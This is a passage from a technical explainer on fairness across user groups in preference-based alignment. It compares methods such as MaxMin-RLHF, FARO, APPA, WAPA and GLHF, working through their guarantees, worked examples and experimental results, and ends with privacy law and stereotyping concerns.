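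Minimizing the largest regret may leave the worst-served group only slightly worse off than the max-min rule would. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) studies the same choice in regression, using the share of variation a model explains in place of reward. Under the regret rule, the worst-served group's result is below the best possible worst-group result by at most the largest remaining regret. A policy that leaves every group with little regret is therefore also nearly optimal by the max-min standard.

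But a small group with intense preferences can still determine the choice under a regret-based rule. If the two extra users rated long answers 9 instead of 1, their regret under the other options would be 9, and the rule would choose long answers.

A minimum group size would stop two people from deciding for a hundred, but it can also override a real minority's preferences. With a minimum of 25 people, the developer in the example would have to merge the 20 oldest users with another group. Merging them with the people aged 30 to 59 would lead to short answers, which the oldest users like least.

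Outsiders can challenge such decisions only if they know about them. Coyne observes that technical reports often give incomplete reasons, or none, for how developers select annotators and combine their judgments.

### When the worst-off group is small

MaxMin-RLHF also serves small groups poorly. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the film review experiment with minorities making up 1% to 20% of annotators. The method served smaller minorities worse, and the two groups scored roughly equally only when the minority reached about 20%.

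The method trains each group's reward model only on that group's comparisons, so the model's error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, a 1% minority supplies 100, and its reward model has about ten times the error of one trained on all 10,000. The policy is then optimized for a poor estimate of the minority's preferences.

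The algorithm also needs enough data to tell which group is worst off. In Mukherjee and colleagues' analysis, the amount guaranteed to be enough grows with the fourth power of 1/gap, where the gap measures how clearly the worst-off group differs from the others. Halving the gap multiplies that amount by 16. Splitting groups more finely to reveal hidden disadvantage therefore makes that disadvantage harder to correct.

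SharedRep-RLHF reduces the problem by training one layer of the reward model on every group's comparisons. This shared layer turns each answer into a few features, and each group has its own weights on those features. In one test on film reviews, the majority wanted short reviews and the minority wanted reviews that were positive and, to a lesser extent, short. The majority's comparisons could therefore help the model learn what the minority meant by short. PAFO's specialist for rare preferences similarly starts from a model trained on everyone's data.

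Mukherjee and colleagues state that every group's error shrinks as the whole dataset grows. This can't be true of the error in each group's own weights, since nobody could estimate the weights of a group that supplied no comparisons. Sharing features can reduce how much data a small group needs, but the group must still supply some.

The table shows how often the minority's score for an answer was higher than its score for the answer from a max-min policy trained on the true rewards. In the maths task, the majority mainly wanted brevity, while the minority mainly wanted answers that guide a student with questions. Both groups cared somewhat about correctness.

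| Minority share | Film reviews: MaxMin | Film reviews: SharedRep | Maths: MaxMin | Maths: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.4% | 25.3% | 19.9% | 29.7% |
| 5% | 25.2% | 26.0% | 4.9% | 25.3% |
| 10% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| 15% | – | – | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 31.5% | 31.7% | 22.8% |

The largest gain, about 20 points, came in the maths task with a 5% minority. Sharing features lowered the win rate by 6 points with a 15% minority and by 9 points with a 20% minority. A group with enough data of its own may lose more than it gains from sharing features with others.

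Some of the variation is probably noise. In the maths task, MaxMin-RLHF did much worse with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, although more data should have helped. Differences between training runs could explain part of that drop, and therefore part of the 20-point gain.

### Fairness as a constraint on the reward model

Choi and colleagues don't choose a policy for the worst-off group. Their method, FARO, instead limits differences between groups in the average probability that the reward model gives to the preferred answer, under one of three definitions of fairness:

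- Demographic parity requires this average to be similar in every group.
- Equalised odds requires it to be similar among comparisons the model ranks correctly, and also among those it ranks incorrectly.
- Counterfactual fairness requires it to be similar among people who share another attribute, such as age, that the developer allows to matter.

A model can satisfy one of these definitions and violate another. Suppose a model gives the preferred answer a probability of 80% whenever it ranks the pair correctly and 30% whenever it doesn't. If it ranks 90% of pairs correctly for one group and 60% for another, it satisfies equalised odds despite an accuracy gap of 30 points. But its average probabilities for the two groups are 75% and 60%, so it violates demographic parity by 15 points.

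The counterfactual definition can reveal problems that demographic parity misses. In the earlier example of 400 users, northerners and southerners have equal accuracy overall. If age is the permitted attribute, the definition requires comparing young northerners with young southerners, whose accuracies differ by 30 points.

FARO adds a penalty for each violation to the usual training loss. It alternates between retraining the reward model and adjusting the penalties, much like the game between a learner and an auditor. To save computation, it compares every other group with a single reference group, so ten groups need 9 comparisons instead of 45. But if each group may differ from the reference group by up to 5 points, two other groups may differ from each other by up to 10, so the choice of reference group matters too.

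The guarantee also weakens as groups get smaller. One part of the permitted error is inversely proportional to the square root of the smallest group's size, so dividing that group into four equal parts doubles that part of the error.

Choi and colleagues first tested the method on a classifier that predicts employment from census data. Each version had the lowest violation of the fairness definition it was trained for. Training for demographic parity reduced the demographic parity violation from 0.037 to 0.007 but barely changed the equalised odds violation, which went from 0.112 to 0.111. Accuracy stayed between 88% and 89%.

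They then trained reward models on PRISM, starting from three small language models, and tested them on BBQ, a set of questions that measures whether models rely on stereotypes. On questions with too little information to answer, the bias score fell for every model under every fairness definition. The largest drop was from 14.7 to 6.8, for Gemma 2 with demographic parity, while accuracy hardly changed.

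This comparison was with the original language models, so training on PRISM without any constraint might have produced some of the same improvement. BBQ also tests how a model treats people described in a question, so it doesn't show whether the reward model became equally accurate for the groups of annotators in PRISM.

### Weights that change during training

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, look for a compromise between averaging over groups and serving only the worst-off one. Each group keeps its preference data private and sends back only scores for the policy's answers. A group's weight is proportional to

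e^((1 − h) / 0.1),

where h is a running average of the group's past rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1. With two groups at 0.8 and 0.7, the weights are 27% and 73%. Once the groups' rewards are nearly equal, the method returns to a plain average.

Each group gets one weight, however many people are in it. If the developer splits the worse-served group into two halves with the same history, the halves together get 84% of the weight, up from 73% for the undivided group, although nobody's preferences or rewards have changed.

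Srewa and colleagues tested APPA on survey questions, with groups defined by country or by US demographic category. It raised the worst-off group's score by up to 28% compared with averaging. On the international questions, it also had the highest average and worst-country scores for all three language models. The rule that serves only the worst-off group did better in a few other cases. For example, with the smallest model, its average score across US demographic groups was 0.82, compared with 0.78 for APPA.

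Another model, which predicts each group's survey answers, supplied both the training rewards and the standard for the final test. The results therefore measure agreement with those predictions, which may differ from what people in the groups think.

Some of the improvement may also come from a smaller reward rather than from the weights. While the weights are active, APPA's formula shrinks the combined reward roughly in proportion to the number of groups. Eight groups with equal weights and a reward of 0.8 each would give a combined reward of 0.1, compared with 0.8 under plain averaging. Unless the training code rescales it, a smaller reward keeps the policy closer to its starting point, whatever the weights are.

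### Choosing whom to ask

A developer can also intervene earlier, by deciding whose preferences to collect. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study a system in which a language model guesses a person's choices from their profile. The developer can replace only some of these guesses with the person's real answers.

The quality of a person's labels is 1 minus their average squared error. The method, WAPA, repeatedly picks the question with the largest

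expected improvement × the person's weight × (the person's current quality + 0.5)^(ρ − 1).

The developer sets the weights and ρ. At ρ = 1, the last factor is always 1, so current quality doesn't matter. At ρ = −5, the same improvement counts about twice as much for someone whose quality is 75% as for someone at 90%. The real answers are unknown in advance, so three other language models help estimate how wrong the guesses are.

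Ding and colleagues tested this on simulated people, with real answers for 20% of comparisons. The designated group was a random tenth of the population. The table shows label quality in one of the four main datasets.

| Priorities | Everyone | Worst-served 10% | Designated group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real answers | 81.9% | 77.1% | 81.0% |
| Equal weights, ρ = 1 | 90.4% | 87.5% | 90.4% |
| Double weight for the designated group, ρ = −5 | 90.2% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

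At ρ = 1, doubling the designated group's weight raised its label quality by 9 to 10 points across the four datasets and gave it more than a third of all questions. Its members had no special need for help, so a developer could produce a similar benefit for almost any group just by designating it. Lowering ρ to −5 moved some of the questions back to people with poor labels.

Ding and colleagues also prove that, if ρ is low enough, the weights no longer affect the choice. The method then serves the worst-off individual, and the developer doesn't need to define any groups. This assumes that a single allocation of questions is best for that person.

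With the third row's priorities, a policy trained on the partly real labels achieved 75% to 86% of the improvement in average prediction quality that a full set of real answers would bring. But the choice of priorities had little effect on the trained policy. In two datasets, four settings changed each measure of prediction quality by at most 0.13 points for people in the training data, while WAPA's lead over asking random questions was at least 0.37 points. This may be because a single policy learns from everyone's labels, so better labels for one group also improve its predictions for others.

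## One policy for overlapping groups

When groups don't overlap, a developer who knows which group each user belongs to can train a separate policy for each group, so that different groups can get different answers. But a 65-year-old woman in the south belongs to several groups at once. Those groups may favour different answers to her question, and she can receive only one. Training a policy for each combination of memberships avoids the conflict, but K groups can produce up to 2^K combinations, many of which may contain too few people to learn from.

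*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proposes an algorithm called GLHF (Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback). It uses one comparison per person to learn a single policy with a guarantee for every group on a list, however much the groups overlap.

The guarantee follows an idea from Blum and Lykouris's *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts* (2019). They argue that groups often want to be served well rather than equally. For example, giving some patients worse treatment to match another group's results would help nobody. They therefore compare each group's results with those of the best rule for that group, so that no group would gain much by running its own system.

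### Distortion

Brodkey and colleagues measure satisfaction with an answer on a scale from 0 to 1, and call a group's average satisfaction its welfare. For each group,

distortion = welfare of the group's best fixed mix of answers / welfare the policy gives the group.

Suppose a group's average satisfaction is 0.9 with short answers and 0.6 with long ones. Its best fixed mix is to always give short answers. A policy that gives each kind half the time has an average satisfaction of 0.75 for this group, so its distortion for the group is 0.9/0.75 = 1.2.

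Distortion can fall below 1 because a policy can treat members of the same group differently. If half of a group values only short answers and the other half only long ones, every fixed mix of the two has a welfare of 0.5. A policy that can tell the two halves apart reaches a welfare of 1, so its distortion is 0.5.

The benchmark depends on how the developer defines the groups. Suppose 60% of young users value only short answers and 40% value only long ones. A policy that always gives them short answers has a distortion of 1 for young users as a whole, which is the best possible value. If the developer lists the 40% as a separate group, the same policy has infinite distortion for that group, because its members never get an answer they value.

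### Why comparisons hide strong preferences

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies distortion for a whole population. In its model, each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, where an answer's score is β times the person's satisfaction with it. Here β measures how reliably people choose the answer they like more, and is not the penalty weight from earlier sections. Someone whose satisfaction is 1 with one answer and 0 with another picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 4.

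Suppose β = 4 and there are many possible answers, one of them special. 17% of users get a satisfaction of 1 from the special answer and 0 from any other. The remaining 83% get 0 from the special answer and 0.1 from any other. The minority's strong preference offsets the majority's weak one, so every comparison splits 50–50. With one comparison per person, no algorithm could find the special answer, however many people took part, even though its welfare is 0.17, about twice that of any other answer.

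Gölz and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, such situations force every algorithm's distortion up to about

(β/2) × (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1).

This factor is 1.08 at β = 1, 1.31 at β = 2 and 2.07 at β = 4, and keeps growing with β. More reliable choices weaken the guarantee because someone with a mild preference then chooses almost like someone with a strong one.

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves this factor with enough data. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average in direct comparisons. In the first section's three-answer example, six of the ten people prefer A to B. A standard reward model still ranks B first, while NLHF would choose A.

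Gölz and colleagues find that ordinary RLHF can do much worse, with distortion that grows exponentially with β. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, analyses a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards. It finds that the loss is moderate unless the answers people compared differ extremely from those the model wrote before RLHF.

All of these results concern the population as a whole, not the groups within it.

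### How GLHF learns

GLHF keeps a mix of answers and a weight for every group. Its structure comes from *Oracle Efficient Algorithms for Groupwise Regret* (2023), which gives a general method for competing with each group's own best rule. It works as follows:

1. Start every group with the same reference mix and the same weight.
2. When a user arrives, combine the mixes of all groups the user belongs to, in proportion to their weights.
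3. Draw one answer from this combined mix and another at random from the remaining answers, and ask the user to choose.
4. In each of the user's groups, shift the mix towards the chosen answer. If it strays too far from the reference mix, pull it back to the permitted distance.
5. Raise the weight of groups whose mix favoured the chosen answer more than the combined mix did, and lower the others.
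6. Repeat with new users, then use the average of the policies from all rounds.

Suppose a user is both young and southern. The young group's mix has 80% short answers and a weight of 0.6, and the southern group's mix has 30% and a weight of 0.4. The combined mix is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60% short answers.

The user picks the long answer. The winning answer's score is the combined mix's probability of the losing answer, or 0.6. The losing answer's score is minus the probability of the winning answer, or −0.4. The average score is 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = −0.2 for the young group's mix and 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.3 for the southern group's. With a step size of 0.5, the young group's weight becomes 0.54 and the southern group's becomes 0.46. The share of long answers rises from 20% to 29% in the young group's mix and from 70% to 79% in the southern group's. The probability that the next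 young southerner gets a short answer falls from 60% to 48%.

Steps this large occur only early on, because each group's step size shrinks as its comparisons accumulate. The algorithm doesn't require group sizes, individual satisfaction levels, or the value of β.

### What the guarantee promises

In a direct comparison, a mix's margin over the policy is its chance of winning minus its chance of losing. Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no fixed mix has an average margin within any listed group of more than

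8 × √(R × H / (T × p)) + 8 × R × H / (T × p).

T is the number of people sampled and p is the group's share of the population, so T × p is the expected number of group members sampled. With the sampling described above, R is the number of possible answers minus 1. H depends on how far the policy may move from the reference mix and on the logarithm of the number of groups.

As with multicalibration, adding groups requires little extra data unless the new groups are small. Going from six groups to 6,000 multiplies the number of people needed by about 2.5, but halving the size of the smallest group doubles that number.

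As the margin shrinks, the distortion limit for every group approaches Gölz and colleagues' factor, which comes from the curve that links satisfaction to choices. At β = 4, a tiny difference in satisfaction produces a margin of 2 per unit of satisfaction, while a full unit produces a margin of only 0.96. Relative to their size, mild preferences can therefore count up to 2/0.96 = 2.07 times as much as strong ones. No algorithm can guarantee a better factor for a group if memberships carry no information about preferences.

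The formula's guarantee is very loose for realistic amounts of data. In the coffee study described below, each training set had about 435 people aged 45 or over. At 95% confidence, the formula allows a margin of about 2.5 for this group, although no margin can exceed 1. A group would need about 2,300 members for the formula to guarantee anything, and about 190,000 for it to guarantee a margin below 0.1. For studies of this size, the evidence that GLHF works must come from experiments.

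The guarantee also covers only the groups on the list. Suppose a third of people are young northerners, a third young southerners and a third old southerners, and all of them value only short answers. If the policy gives short answers to young southerners alone, half of the young people and half of the southerners get what they want, so distortion is 2 for both groups. But only a third of the whole population does, so overall distortion is 3. The young southerners count in both groups, which lowers the distortion for each. A developer can prevent this by adding the whole population to the list, but must also add any intersection that needs its own protection.

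### Groups whose members share a favourite

The most important result for choosing groups is a second, sharper limit. With unlimited data,

welfare from the policy ≥ welfare of the best fixed mix − (F − 1) × disagreement,

where F is the limiting factor. Disagreement is the welfare the group would have if all its members got their own favourite answers, minus the welfare of its best fixed mix. If everyone in the group has the same favourite and the policy is allowed to always give it, disagreement is zero and the distortion limit falls to 1.

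In the example of 400 users, suppose mainstream users value only short answers and dissenters value only long ones. The table shows the distortion limit at β = 4, using whichever of the two results is stronger.

| Group | Members with the most common favourite | Distortion limit |
|---|---|---|
| Young people | 60% | 2.07 |
| Young southerners | 70% | 1.85 |
| Young northerners | 90% | 1.14 |
| Mainstream users, or dissenters | 100% | 1.00 |

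The actual distortion may be much lower. But the table shows why groups that predict preferences have stronger guarantees. Grouping by age is nearly useless here, adding region helps some people, and grouping by behaviour is ideal.

Groups can depend only on information available when the chatbot answers, so the developer would have to use users' earlier choices to identify dissenters. If an algorithm put a fifth of each type in the wrong group, the limits would rise to about 1.2 for the group of mostly mainstream users and 1.7 for the other.

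### Four coffees and a blue sky

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on ratings from the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people rated four coffees from 1 to 5. They set aside 375 people to help choose the groups, which left 3,369. The six groups were everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people with low to moderate coffee expertise, parents, and people who work from home.

They turned the ratings into satisfaction scores from 0 to 1 and trained on one simulated comparison per person, in which the higher-rated coffee won. They then measured welfare using the ratings of people left out of training. A cap limited how far the policies could move from an equal mix, so nobody could get the same coffee more than about 73% of the time. The same cap applied to each group's best fixed mix.

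A second study used only simulated ratings. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" while posing as 16 kinds of people, who differed in age, education, technical background and preferred writing style. The study used these ratings to create 1,497 simulated respondents, again with six groups. The table shows average worst-group distortion.

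| Policy | Coffee | Sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with six groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance of every option | 1.12 | 1.74 |

GLHF with one group uses the same algorithm without the group memberships, so most of the improvement over NLHF comes from knowing people's groups. The 95% interval for that improvement is 0.15 to 0.25 for coffee and 0.28 to 0.31 for the sky.

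However, serving coffees at random did better for the worst-off group than either policy shared by everyone. Those policies moved towards the coffees most people liked and left several groups worse off than before. Most of GLHF's lead over NLHF on coffee therefore comes from avoiding this harm, and it beats the random mix by only 0.04. When people's simulated choices were very noisy (β of 1 or less), a version of GLHF that compared random pairs did slightly worse than the random mix. In the sky study, the random mix did badly because two of the six answers were wrong.

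The choice of groups also favours GLHF. In the coffee study, Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups by judgment, guided by the 375 reserved people, and had explored the data before that. In the reserved sample, the preferences of three of the five subgroups conflicted with those of the population, and a shared policy is bound to do badly for such groups. The sky study used a fixed rule, but that rule picked the four subgroups least aligned with everyone else and one that was more typical. Randomly chosen groups would probably have shown a smaller benefit from GLHF.

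The simulated respondents make the task even easier. The language model rated each answer separately, and the researchers randomly combined ratings from the same kind of person, so simulated people of the same kind have no lasting individual tastes. The groups also reveal three of the four traits that define each kind. Real people differ much more within such groups.

Distortion values also depend on which rating counts as zero satisfaction. Both studies use the lowest rating. In the earlier example with a distortion of 1.2, the satisfaction scores of 0.9 and 0.75 correspond to ratings of 4.6 and 4 on a 1-to-5 scale. Dividing those ratings directly would give a distortion of 1.15.

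Neither study compares GLHF with other methods that use group memberships, such as max-min training. Max-min would also be harder to judge by distortion, because it can leave every group but the worst-off far from its own best result.

### From four coffees to a chatbot

The theory covers one prompt with a fixed list of possible answers. A chatbot receives an endless variety of prompts, each with countless possible answers, and GLHF cannot apply what it learns about one prompt to another. Longer lists also require data from more people. With the sampling described above, the number needed is proportional to the number of answers minus 1, so 100 answers would require 33 times as many people as four.

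The developer also has to know each user's groups before answering, and the law restricts the use of data about some of the most obvious ones. In the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data* prohibits processing data that reveal someone's ethnicity, religion or political opinions, or that concern their health or sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, an amendment to the EU's AI Act that took effect in July 2026 makes it easier to process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and reduce bias. The amendment may help auditors, but GLHF would use the data for every answer, which is harder to justify as strictly necessary.

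A chatbot could infer users' group memberships from conversations instead of asking. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026), 18 regular ChatGPT users judged 215 inferences drawn from their own chat histories. They were more often curious than distressed. Most of the discomfort arose when an inference misrepresented them or when they didn't expect the system to use it. They were much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using the inferences than with the chatbot's provider using them. The sample is too small to estimate reliably how common these reactions are.

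Keeping the memberships secret may not be enough to protect them. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that outsiders who interact with someone's personalised AI agent can work out parts of its hidden profile of that person from its choices. Stronger personalisation by group would presumably make memberships easier to guess.

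Stereotyping is also a risk. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models demographic profiles of 1,000 real people and asked the models to answer survey questions for those people. The profiles helped five of the models match people's own answers better. But for 55% to 83% of people, those five models' answers were closer to the group's typical answers than the person's own answers were. When answers from other members of the same group were used instead of the models' answers, the figure was about 50%.

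A model that knows only someone's demographics makes the smallest errors by predicting something close to the group's typical answer, so what Zhong and colleagues call stereotyping would happen even with the best possible guess. When they replaced the profiles with simulated conversations, the answers moved away from the typical ones but didn't become more accurate in most models. For GPT-5.1, the average correlation with people's own answers was 0.61 with profiles, 0.54 to 0.57 with conversations, and 0.58 with no information about the person.

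GLHF has the same limitation by design, because it gives everyone with the same memberships the same mix. In the example, the ten dissenters among the 100 young northerners would mostly get short answers, even if the policy had a distortion of 1 for that group.

People also disagree about whether answers should differ by group at all. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) examines whether chatbots answer people differently depending on the gender or ethnicity their first name suggests. It treats differences as most harmful when some users get worse answers or the answers reinforce stereotypes. GLHF's mixes at least come from choices that group members made, not from a model's assumptions about them. But a user who gets a simpler explanation without asking for one may not care where the assumption came from. A developer could let users see which groups shape their answers and leave any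 of them except the group that contains all users.
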